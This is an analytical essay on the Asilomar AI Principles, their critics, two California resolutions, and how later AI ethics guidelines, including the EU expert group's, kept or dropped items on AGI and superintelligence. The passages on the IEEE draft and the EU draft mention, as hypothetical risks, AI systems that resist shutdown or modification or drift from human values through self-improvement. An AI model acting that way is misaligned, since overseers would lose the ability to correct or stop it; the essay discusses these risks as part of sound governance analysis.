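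By 2019 there were enough lists like FLI's for scholars to study them as a genre. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), by Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark, examined prominent statements of values for AI and machine learning. (This Greene is not Joshua Greene, the psychologist who discussed shared benefit with FLI.) The paper used frame analysis, a method of reading documents for what their writers take for granted and which questions this rules out. Its conclusions concern the genre more than any single list.

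Greene and his co-authors found that such statements tended to treat AI's arrival as inevitable and its ethical problems as the same for all humanity, with experts handling these problems mainly by designing better systems. This view leaves little room for asking whether anyone should build a particular system, or for blaming the business decisions behind it. They also thought that the statements borrowed critics' language and fitted it into this narrower view, so that a company could talk about fairness without giving up anything its critics had objected to.

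Much of this fits the Asilomar list. The preamble presents AI's "continued development" as desirable. Principle 9 places responsibility on designers and builders and does not mention owners, buyers or investors, and principle 3 describes an exchange only between researchers and policy-makers. The words "public" and "democratic" do not appear in any of the 23 principles.

Other parts fit less well. Principle 16 says people should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions, so refusing an AI system is an option, at least on paper, and principle 23 leaves room for refusing superintelligence. The claim about borrowing critics' language is also a weaker fit, because the list leaves out bias and discrimination, which many critics of AI put first in 2019.

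### Blue and Hogan: longtermism and industry

In their 2024 paper, Blue and Hogan accused FLI of using the principles to promote longtermism. They also thought the process kept the public out and strengthened industry's control over AI policy. They drew on the German paper by Bartosch and colleagues for their reading of individual principles. Bartosch and colleagues had wanted more attention to strong AI, but Blue and Hogan considered that attention the main problem.

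They argued that the conference dwelt on "existential risks and doomsday speculations" while AI systems were already harming people, and that FLI's approach meant "downplaying known harms of current AI deployment". They listed the known harms, so the claim is easy to test.

| Harm named by Blue and Hogan | Where the Asilomar list covers it |
|---|---|
| Surveillance and loss of privacy | Principles 12 and 13 |
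| Deepening inequality | Principles 14 and 15 |
| Racism and sexism | Not by name; principle 11 covers dignity and rights |
| Labour issues | Only in a sample research question under principle 2 |
| Consolidation of corporate power | Principles 17 and 23, for very advanced systems only |
| Damage to the environment | Nowhere |

The claim is right about the environment, largely right about labour and bias, and wrong about privacy and inequality. Existential risk is not the focus of the text either. Only principle 21 contains the word "existential", and 18 of the 23 principles can apply to systems in use in 2017. Blue and Hogan also wrote that the principles assume AI will develop superintelligence, but the Capability Caution principle starts from the lack of consensus on that question.

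Some of Blue and Hogan's evidence for longtermism in the principles is thin. They connected principle 14, that AI should benefit as many people as possible, with "maximized self-interest consistent with longtermism". The German team had reasonably worried that the wording might lead readers to take the common good to be a sum of self-interests, but longtermists ask people to make sacrifices for strangers who don't exist yet. Blue and Hogan also described effective altruism as Bostrom's idea and as a belief in wealth creation. Effective altruism is a movement that the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord helped to found, and its central idea is to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The word "longtermism" was barely in use, if at all, when FLI drafted the list, though Bostrom had been making the underlying argument for more than a decade.

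The charge of agenda-setting is more convincing as a claim about how the list helped FLI's cause. Scott Alexander, a sympathetic attendee, thought the conference had made AI safety research respectable. The press then gave most of its attention to the alarming items, and FLI later returned to them. In March 2023, when it called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, it described the Asilomar principles as widely endorsed and quoted principle 20, one of the long-term items. Those endorsements included people who had signed because of privacy, though FLI could argue that they had endorsed principle 20 too, since it was on the list they signed.

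It is unclear whether this attention left less for present harms. Blue and Hogan did not measure any shift of money or effort from one to the other, and a newspaper that ran a story about Hawking and killer robots might otherwise have run nothing about AI that day.

They repeated Stilgoe and Maynard's complaint about public engagement and added some history. In 2000, veterans of the 1975 meeting on genetic engineering returned to Asilomar with ethicists, lawyers and officials. They agreed that their old model no longer suited the times, because opinions had become polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Paul Berg, who had led the 1975 effort, wrote in 2008 that it would be too late for this kind of self-regulation once corporate scientists dominated a field. Corporate scientists arguably dominated AI by 2017. Many of the leading researchers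 at FLI's meeting worked for Google, DeepMind, Facebook or OpenAI. Of FLI's sponsors, Tallinn had invested in DeepMind, and Musk co-chaired OpenAI, then a non-profit.

Blue and Hogan's best example of industry's power comes from a few years later, when Google dismissed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its research on AI ethics, and no published principle prevented it. This shows that principles are weak, not that they serve industry. The list contained no request for legislation, which was convenient for companies, but several items would cost them money if enforced, including people's control over their data and the broad sharing of AI's profits. In a 2023 letter, FLI asked the leading laboratories to stop their most valuable work for six months. Blue and Hogan themselves noted how badly this request clashed with the industry's pursuit of profit, which makes it harder to claim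 that FLI was advancing the industry's interests.

The best defence of the list against the charge of neglect predates the paper. In 2017 the organisers wrote that the collection was "by no means comprehensive", and Aguirre's view that concern should grow with capability allowed for plenty of concern about present problems. Lin saw norms as a check on a market economy that would otherwise decide everything. But Aguirre's rule would lead people to underrate the harm that simple systems can do. COMPAS, the program that scored defendants, was simple by the standards of 2017, and it could still help to keep someone in jail.

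### California's two resolutions

Politicians in California took up the principles twice. On 5 April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215). A concurrent resolution states the opinion of both houses of the legislature. It does not need the governor's signature, and one like this creates no duties. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the principles as "guiding values for the development of artificial intelligence and of related public policy".

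Seventy-three legislators, both Democrats and Republicans, co-sponsored the resolution, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). The Assembly passed it on 25 June. LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) records that the Senate adopted it on 30 August by 39 votes to none, with one senator not voting. The Secretary of State filed it on 7 September.

The Future of Life Institute promptly celebrated the California legislature's endorsement in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). It called the principles "the most widely adopted effort of their kind" and added the legislature to its list of endorsers, alongside Hassabis, Bengio and more than 3,800 others. The title slightly overstates the endorsement, since the governor and the state's agencies had not endorsed the principles.

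Because the resolution covered the whole list, the California legislature formally supported the long-term principles along with the rest. These called for strict controls on self-improving AI (principle 22), planning for existential risks, and building superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Less than two years earlier, a White House report had concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. The two positions are compatible, because a legislator could vote for principle 22 without changing any policy, but the legislature had now endorsed a text covering a subject that the federal report had set aside.

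CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) lists discussions of 20 and 31 minutes in committee and 6 and 5 minutes on the floors of the two houses, about an hour in total for 23 principles. Like the people who signed on FLI's website, legislators could only accept or reject the list as a whole, so the vote doesn't show what any of them believed about superintelligence. It partly answers the complaint that nobody outside the conference had a say, because elected representatives voted on the principles, though they didn't change the wording.

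Five years later, after ChatGPT had made AI a daily news story, Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced an almost identical measure, ACR 96, on 12 June 2023. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), a staff analysis for the committee's 11 July hearing, gives the reasons for supporting it. It cites public worries about mass job losses, manipulation, surveillance, biased algorithms and human extinction, as well as AI's promise in curing diseases and protecting the environment. The staff judged the principles as relevant in 2023 as in 2017. They acknowledged that the principles were not legally binding, but said they would give legislators a useful framework for considering facial recognition, licence plate readers, social media algorithms and automated decisions.

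Nearly all the examples in this argument are near-term issues. The staff even wrote that the measure "does not speak specifically to the existential threat", which signatories of the one-sentence statement on AI and extinction had raised that May. But a page earlier, the staff had reprinted principle 21, which mentions "catastrophic or existential risks".

They also credited the list with things it does not contain. According to the analysis, the principles encourage uses of AI that benefit the environment and put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, though no principle mentions the environment or profits. Hoover's statement named fairness among the principles, but none of them covers fair treatment by machines. People in Sacramento seem to have endorsed what they expected a set of AI principles to say.

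No organisation registered support or opposition. The committee approved the measure 10 to 0 and put it on the consent calendar, which legislators use for uncontroversial business, and the Assembly adopted it 74 to 0 on 14 August. Binding bills made less progress. According to the committee's analysis, a Senate committee had held back a proposal for a state office of AI, and a bill regulating automated decision tools had also stalled.

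The California legislature never adopted ACR 96. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) gives its last action as a referral to the Senate's judiciary committee on 23 August 2023, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) marks it as failed. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, labels it "Enacted 2024-11-30". This is almost certainly a mistake, because California's two-year legislative session ended that day and measures that had not passed lapsed. The 2018 resolution is therefore the legislature's only formal endorsement of the principles from these years.

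## What later ethics documents kept and left out, 2018 to 2021

The California legislature endorsed all 23 Asilomar AI Principles in August 2018, but most organisations that wanted AI principles in those years wrote their own. Universities, companies and international bodies published dozens of documents, usually non-binding, that stated values or principles for AI. These documents generally kept privacy and shared benefit and added fairness in the sense of equal treatment, which the Asilomar list lacked. Most left out AGI and superintelligence.

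The table compares the Asilomar list with six later documents. It counts only the text that states a document's principles or requirements, because remarks in a preamble or scope section don't call for any action.

| Instrument | Privacy | Shared benefit | Fairness | AGI or superintelligence | Self-improvement | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Only in sharing gains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
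| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | No | Yes | No | AGI | No | Implied |
| Google, June 2018 | Yes | Total benefit only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Montréal, December 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No principle on it | No principle on it | No principle on it |
| OECD, May 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Beijing, May 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | No | Unspecified "potential risks" |
| UNESCO, November 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

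The self-improvement column has the fewest entries. The OpenAI Charter and the Beijing AI Principles both discuss AGI, but neither has a counterpart to principle 22, which calls for strict controls on self-improving systems.

### Google, Montréal and the OECD

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's principles after thousands of employees had protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The Asilomar participants had opposed only an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Pichai went further and promised that Google would not design weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, though it would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

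In its 2018 AI principles, Google said it would proceed where it believed that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. This is a weaker commitment than Asilomar's principle 15, which calls for sharing AI's prosperity with all of humanity. A product could pass Google's test by making a few people much richer and nobody poorer.

Google's list contains nothing on AGI, although Google owned DeepMind, whose founders had set out to build it, and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had signed the Asilomar list. Pichai's safety objective does use some terms from research on advanced AI. It commits Google to best practice in "AI safety research" and, in appropriate cases, to testing systems in constrained environments. A team with a dangerous new model could apply this objective, but the principles would not help the team recognise the danger.

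Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has ten principles. It followed more than a year of research and consultation with citizens, experts, officials and industry, according to Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The organisers started from seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The final version has new principles on solidarity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability.

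The process behind the declaration was close to the open one that Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard had found lacking at Asilomar. It produced a principle on the environment, which the Asilomar list lacks, and none on superintelligence. The citizens may not have considered superintelligence, since none of the seven starting values would have prompted them to discuss it. The Caution principle, under which developers should anticipate the harmful consequences of AI as far as possible, could still be applied to it. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Asilomar list, helped to write the declaration, so at least one person involved took superintelligence seriously.

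The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its principles on 22 May 2019, six weeks after the European Union's expert group had published its guidelines. Its safety principle resembles the Asilomar one. AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, however capable they are. But the OECD's definition of AI at the time covered only machines that work towards "human-defined objectives". The German scientists who criticised the Asilomar list had feared a strong AI that sets its own goals, which would arguably have fallen outside this definition. The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023.

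### UNESCO's one sentence on the long term

The longest of these instruments is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The member states adopted it on 23 November 2021. Its 141 numbered paragraphs cover remedies for people harmed by biased algorithms, protection for whistle-blowers, the carbon footprint of AI systems, retraining for workers, toy robots, brain-computer interfaces and the survival of local dialects. In a document this long, lack of space cannot explain the absence of AGI. Superintelligence, self-improvement and human extinction do not come up either. The word "existential" occurs once, in a paragraph that describes the environment as an "existential necessity" for humanity and other living beings.

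The member states came closest to a long-term item in paragraph 2, in the section on scope. They wrote that in the long term AI systems could "challenge humans' special sense of experience and agency", and so raise concerns about self-understanding, autonomy, worth and dignity. The worry is about how people will think of themselves beside capable machines, rather than about human survival. The sentence comes before the values, principles and policy areas, and no later paragraph sets out what governments should do about it.

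Several operative paragraphs would nevertheless apply to a superintelligent system, because their wording does not depend on how capable the AI is. Paragraph 25 calls for risk assessment and for measures to "preclude" harm where harm to people or society is possible. Read literally, that is stricter than Asilomar's principle 21, which requires only effort proportionate to a risk's expected impact. Paragraph 26 leaves the final decision to people when the consequences may be irreversible or a matter of life and death.

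The precautionary principle, which the German scientists had wanted to apply to strong AI, appears by name only in paragraph 86, on the environment. There the member states wrote that precaution must prevail unless someone can show that an AI application will have its intended effect or that its safeguards justify its use. A government could stretch this rule to cover self-improving systems, but its officials would have to find it among provisions on energy-efficient computing.

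### The chapter missing from the IEEE's first edition

The engineers' association IEEE initially wrote far more about artificial general intelligence than the Asilomar participants did, but kept almost none of it. The first draft of its guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), came out three weeks before the Asilomar conference and included a chapter titled "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". The chapter's committee argued that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that engineers may find it hard to add safety to a finished system.

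The committee illustrated the second point with the programming language C. The designers of C marked the end of each piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This saved memory, but it also made the language vulnerable to buffer overflows, an attack that was still among the most common and damaging decades later. The committee suggested that the designers might have avoided the flaw if they had thought about security at the start, and that AI teams should likewise consider early on whether their methods will produce a system that people can align with their interests.

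The committee also recommended that operators be able to shut a system down and modify it without resistance from the system. It recommended confinement and monitoring as a backup for a design that is already safe. It said organisations should set up review boards of impartial experts and decide in advance which events call for a special review, such as a system greatly exceeding expectations or performing "rapid self-improvement".

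The IEEE committee's trigger depends on what a system does, whatever its designers planned. This closes a gap in Asilomar's principle 22, which covers only systems "designed to" improve themselves.

The draft also shows where the wording of Asilomar's last principle came from. The committee wanted researchers to adopt a norm, quoted from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that highly capable AI should benefit everyone and serve "widely shared ethical ideals". Nearly the same wording makes up most of principle 23, and its title, Common Good, is also Bostrom's name for the norm. The Asilomar participants therefore approved wording that people worried about superintelligence were already using.

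The IEEE released a second draft in December 2017, which again included the chapter on AGI. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* collects the public's comments on that draft. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition (2019), has eleven chapters, none of them about AGI. In the acknowledgements, the editors thanked the committee chaired by Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of FLI, and explained that they had left out its chapter "for timing reasons". They said the IEEE might publish the chapter in a later version or elsewhere once it had passed review.

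The editors left out two other chapters for the same reason, on autonomous weapons and on extended reality, which includes virtual reality. Two of the three missing chapters dealt with the most contentious subjects in the draft, which could cast doubt on the official explanation. But extended reality was not contentious, which makes that explanation easier to believe. The 2019 edition gave engineers eight general principles on matters such as human rights, transparency and competence, but no advice about systems that improve themselves.

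### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. The Charter's coverage is nearly the reverse of that of Google's principles. It makes commitments on AGI, long-term safety, competitive racing and broad benefit, but has nothing on privacy, bias or the explanation of decisions. Like the other documents, it has no rule on AI self-improvement.

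OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Asilomar list has no such definition. The Charter's is loose, since people may disagree about which work counts and how much is "most", but someone could try to apply it. OpenAI's mission was to make sure that such systems benefit all of humanity. It promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and said its main duty was to humanity. This is close to Asilomar principle 23, except that OpenAI applied the idea to its own conduct and to AGI, which should arrive before superintelligence.

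In its most unusual commitment, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It feared that the late stages of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

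Asilomar's principle 5 calls only for teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, without naming any team. The Charter identifies who would have to stop competing, and roughly when. That makes it much easier to hold OpenAI to its word, although OpenAI alone would judge whether the conditions had arisen. If its managers gave a careful rival a 45% chance of building AGI within two years, but the rival's own engineers put the chance at 60%, OpenAI would have to stop under the rival's estimate but not under its own.

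The promise also doesn't cover a race against a reckless rival. Such a rival isn't "value-aligned", so OpenAI would have no duty to stop competing, and might even conclude that it should try to win.

OpenAI added to this pressure by also committing to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it thought advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. The argument has some force, since companies and governments listen more readily to the people who build the leading systems. But a laboratory that must stay at the front will speed up when its competitors do, and they can reason the same way about OpenAI. The Charter settles this conflict only when a trustworthy rival is about to succeed.

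OpenAI also qualified its commitment to openness. It was publishing most of its research at the time, but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and expected sharing work on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Asilomar participants had asked for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" without considering that some results might be dangerous to publish. On this point the Charter is closer to the IEEE's first draft than to the Asilomar principles, because the IEEE committee had also favoured openness for safety research but thought the case for publishing other research was less clear.

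OpenAI has since changed its wording. Fortune (2026) found in the company's official filings that in 2016 and 2017 it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The Charter has "broadly distributed", without "evenly". Alnoor Ebrahim, a critic quoted by Fortune, pointed out that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, and he expected this to make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for it. In the newsletter article *Their principles*, caput counted 12 uses of "AGI" in the Charter and two in OpenAI's more recent principles. A comparison on index.vn found that the 2026 text has fewer promises by OpenAI and more suggestions for governments and the rest of the industry.

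### The Beijing AI Principles

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng and colleagues, 2019) came closer than any other later document to Asilomar's combination of AI ethics and catastrophic risk. They appeared on 25 May 2019, three days after the OECD's principles. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence organised the release. The 15 principles cover research and development, use, and governance.

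The last of the 15 principles, Long-term Planning, encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and says people should consider "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature in the future. As a principle, it is part of the operative text, unlike UNESCO's sentence on the long term. Another principle, Harmony and Cooperation, calls for worldwide cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The word "malicious" means this does not rule out ordinary competition between companies, which principle 5 of the Asilomar list would also restrain if it led to carelessness.

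Zeng and his colleagues filled several of Asilomar's gaps in the same short text. They wrote that developers should make systems as fair as possible and reduce discrimination and bias, and that AI should benefit the environment as well as people. They wanted everyone affected to be able to give informed consent, and to have a way to withdraw their data if something unexpected happened. They also wanted society to take a "cautious attitude" towards applications that could have huge effects on employment.

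The Long-term Planning principle is weak, however. It encourages research and the consideration of designs, but it sets no limits on what anyone may build and names no one responsible. Asilomar's principle 22 is much stricter. A Chinese ministry could satisfy Long-term Planning by funding one institute to study superintelligence while companies developed it without restriction. The Adaptation and Moderation principle even discourages governance that hinders AI's proper use, so regulators should match their measures to the current state of the technology. This fits poorly with the German scientists' view that people must have every important safeguard ready before strong AI arrives.

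The Beijing AI Principles also differed from the OpenAI Charter on openness. They encouraged open AI platforms to prevent monopolies and spread the benefits, with no exception for dangerous research. Open platforms help with shared benefit, and secrecy may help with safety. The Asilomar list recognises both goals, but neither it nor the Beijing list ranks them.

Peking University and Tsinghua University endorsed the Beijing AI Principles on the day of their release. According to China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), they were published jointly with an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The league thus put its name to a principle on superintelligence, a subject Google had left out of its own list. Membership of the league doesn't prove that any company's managers had thought about that principle, and the endorsement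 did not bind them.

In June 2019 a Chinese national expert committee issued AI governance principles. New America's *Translation* lists Zeng among the committee's members. The principles kept the idea of continuing research into the risks of more advanced AI, but not the words AGI and superintelligence. That October, a German data protection journal reprinted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's stronger *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) with the Long-term Planning principle intact.

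### What the surveys of guidelines counted

Six documents are a small sample, and several scholars have surveyed many more. Their results are often cited as evidence that AI ethics has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the researchers had a category for such risk.

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) has no separate category for catastrophic risk. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 documents by searching the web and following references, then read and coded them by hand, finding 11 groups of values. Transparency was the most common, in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, while privacy appeared in 47. Concern about a superintelligent machine would have had to go under non-maleficence, the duty not to cause harm, which they found in 60 documents. They reported that the guidelines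 mostly understood harm as discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury, and less often as damage to long-term social well-being. This suggests that catastrophic risk was not prominent, but the study doesn't report how many documents mentioned it.

Their search also ended in April 2019, a month before the OECD and Beijing principles, and did not include documents in Chinese. TechNode (2019) noted that many Chinese researchers could read the English-language statements, while few people outside China knew about those from Tencent and Baidu. The survey of the "global landscape" therefore probably missed some of the evidence from China, which soon afterwards produced the clearest exception.

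Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared the principles in six documents, including the Asilomar list. They found that four traditional principles of medical ethics covered nearly all of the 47 principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it. Their discussion of non-maleficence mentions Asilomar's warnings about an arms race and recursive self-improvement, and its heading includes "capability caution". But the five principles alone give only a general duty to avoid harm, without mentioning superintelligence as a possible source.

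In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld and colleagues hand-coded 36 prominent documents from governments, companies and campaign groups, and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. They found one of these principles, "consideration of long term effects", in about a third of the documents. The category is broad enough to cover both a developer who thinks about what a hiring program will do to a town in 20 years and one who fears human extinction. The figure is therefore a rough upper limit on attention to catastrophic risk.

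The same study shows that a broad category can exaggerate agreement on near-term issues too. Fjeld and colleagues found the theme of fairness and non-discrimination in all 36 documents, including the Asilomar list. That list has no principle against bias, and it qualified because the theme included the fair distribution of AI's benefits. The 100% figure is correct under their definition, but it doesn't mean that all 36 documents had a principle against bias.

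The largest survey, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023), reviewed 200 guidelines and recommendations and identified 17 recurring principles, with transparency and reliability near the top. It also recorded whether each document covered short-term impacts, long-term impacts or both, and very few covered only the long term. This is better evidence than the absence of a superintelligence category from another survey's list, because the researchers checked each document for this distinction. The survey doesn't show how many of the documents covering both had more than a single sentence like UNESCO's on the long term.

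Hagendorff (2020) made the most direct claim that ethics guidelines left out AGI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* compared 22 guidelines and marked which of 22 issues each one covered. Privacy, fairness and accountability each appeared in about 80% of them. AGI was not among the 22 issues, but in a separate passage on omissions, Hagendorff wrote that the guidelines did not discuss it. He thought this omission could be justified because the technology was speculative, but he did not excuse their neglect of political abuse or of AI's hidden social and environmental harms. He conceded that guidelines might still discuss AGI as a line of research to prohibit, because many people in the field took its dangers seriously.

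His claim describes most guidelines well, but it is wrong for at least three of the 22 in his sample: the Asilomar list, the OpenAI Charter and the Beijing principles.

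## Why the long-term items were left out

The later ethics instruments left out AGI and superintelligence, mostly without explanation. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI is the most useful case because it published a draft and a final text, and some members talked to journalists about the editing.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the group's 52 members in 2018 and asked them for ethics guidelines first and policy recommendations later. They published a draft on 18 December 2018. The public consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to the Commission's web page for the draft, *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The final text came out on 8 April 2019.

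The group knew the Asilomar list. The group took its ethical principles from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was also a member of the group. AI4People had merged six sets of principles, including Asilomar's, into five broad principles such as "do good" and "do no harm".

### The December draft and the April text

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) has a section on "critical concerns" with five parts. Four cover identifying people without their consent, machines that pose as people, governments that score their citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth is headed "Potential longer-term concerns".

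In that part the members conceded that all current AI worked only in particular domains and that any worry about the distant future was speculative. They wrote that the probability might be very low, but the harm could in some cases be very high. They gave artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and "Unsupervised Recursively Self-Improving" AGI as examples, and wanted resources put into reducing the uncertainty about such risks.

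The group explained each example in a footnote. On self-improving AGI, they warned that even if the designers carefully gave the first system human values, nothing guarantees that those values would survive each round of improvement. Asilomar's principle 22 gives no such reason for its strict controls. On consciousness, they warned that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and might need rights, and noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan already aimed to build them. They used "moral agent" to mean a system that reaches its own moral conclusions and acts on them, which would make it hard to keep people responsible for the results.

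The members called the part on longer-term concerns "highly controversial" and wrote that they had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns. But a similar notice appears above the full list of five concerns, so they had not agreed about face recognition or citizen scoring either.

The final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) keeps a shorter paragraph on longer-term concerns. The members wrote that the possible impact, combined with the uncertainty, "calls for regular assessments of these topics". They named the topics only in a footnote, where they added superintelligence to the draft's examples and reported that some members accept these as long-term concerns while many others find them unrealistic.

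| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | In the first chapter of guidance, on ethical purpose | Near the end, after all three chapters of guidance |
| Named examples | In the main text | In a footnote |
| Explanation of the dangers | A footnote on each example | None |
| Disagreement | "Highly controversial", no agreement | Some accept the examples, many others do not |
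| Proposed response | Spend resources on reducing uncertainty | Regular assessments |
| Requirements for AI systems | Ten, none on the subject | Seven, none on the subject |

The last row matters most for anyone who applies the guidelines. The seven final requirements cover human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. AGI is not among them, but it was not among the draft's ten requirements either. The editing removed the explanation and moved the subject further from the guidance. The draft's summary of its first chapter had at least told readers to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern", which included longer-term risks.

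Some of the requirements could still apply to very capable systems. In the draft, the members wanted more testing and stricter governance for systems with more autonomy. They also wanted systems to keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser", that is, when people correct them less often. Researchers on catastrophic risk study the same problem in machines whose work people can no longer check. In the final text, the members wrote that safety measures should depend on the size of the risk, which depends on the system's capabilities. A regulator could apply that sentence to a self-improving system, though nothing in the requirements would prompt this.

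### Metzinger's account

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, has given the fullest account of the editing. Journalists Klöver and Fanta interviewed him and other members for *No red lines* when the final text came out.

Metzinger said the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online clothes shop Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed red lines against research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pushed to delete the term "red lines". The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and instead uses "concerns" and "tensions". Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation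 BEUC, also a member, named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, as the leading opponent of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the group if the part on long-term risks stayed in. The article does not attribute this claim to a named witness and contains no reply from Floridi or Dignum. Metzinger himself conceded that the long-term scenarios were very unlikely but thought people should not ignore them.

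The journalists were also wrong to write that the section had "disappeared completely" apart from the footnote, because the paragraph in the main text is still there. Metzinger exaggerated too when he wrote, in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, that the guidelines ignore long-term risks. The guidelines do call for regular assessments, though this is a weak measure.

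The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström supported Metzinger's account. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, wrote that the two of them had worked on passages for the guidelines, without success "as regards what actually ended up in the final version". His account is useful evidence that people offered more text on the subject, but he is not an independent witness, since some of the rejected text was his.

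In slides for the European Parliament dated 19 March, almost three weeks before the guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) had already complained that industry dominated them and that no non-negotiable red lines were left. He added that in some situations no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, so guidelines under which developers need only weigh and record trade-offs give them no reason to stop.

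Metzinger called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but "the best in the world on the subject". In the same op-ed, which Häggström quotes, he wrote that the substance had been destroyed on three levels: long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. The last two concern present AI, so he was describing a process that weakened both agendas, and any explanation that covers only AGI is incomplete.

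### A mandate for products in use

A committee that has to govern existing products may have no reason to discuss future ones. *AI in the EU* (Larsson, 2021) describes the group's task as guidance on ethical issues "related to the use of AI in Europe". The members addressed the guidelines to people who develop, deploy or use AI. They said they did not want to write "yet another list of core values", and they planned to turn the principles into requirements and then into an assessment list that a company could work through.

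This purpose favours subjects that a company can usefully check. A bank can check whether its lending program rejects women more often than men, and whether customers can appeal. Checking whether the program will one day rewrite itself and abandon human values would be no use, because a lending program won't do that. Nearly every company in Europe in 2019 would have answered "not applicable" to an assessment question on AGI.

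But the same group wrote the long-term part of the December draft under the same mandate, so not all of its members thought the subject was outside their task. The group also kept autonomous weapons among the critical concerns in the final text, although defence ministries, not ordinary companies, decide whether to use them.

UNESCO's recommendation is a better counterexample to the idea that narrow mandates kept AGI out, because its member states had a very broad remit and still adopted no principle on AGI. A narrow mandate probably explains why AGI was missing from the EU's requirements, but it doesn't explain why the explanatory footnotes were removed.

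### Consensus and the people in the room

Committees that need general agreement tend to drop whatever their members dispute, and the EU group seems to fit this pattern well. The part its members called "highly controversial" shrank, and two members reportedly threatened to leave over it. A public body that wants to announce that 52 experts agree has good reason to take even two such threats seriously.

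The process also left little time to settle disputes. In its response to the draft, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch recalled criticism that the group had too little time to deliberate and met in 14 parallel working groups. After the consultation closed, the members had about two months to deal with more than 500 comments, and shortening a disputed paragraph is quicker than agreeing on a better one.

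However, Asilomar also required consensus, and its long-term items were adopted. Each principle needed the support of at least 90% of participants. In a group of 52, that means 47 votes, so five members could object without blocking the text, and Floridi and Dignum alone could not have stopped it. But the final footnote refers to "many others" who found the examples unrealistic. If that meant six or more members, the text would have failed at the Asilomar threshold too.

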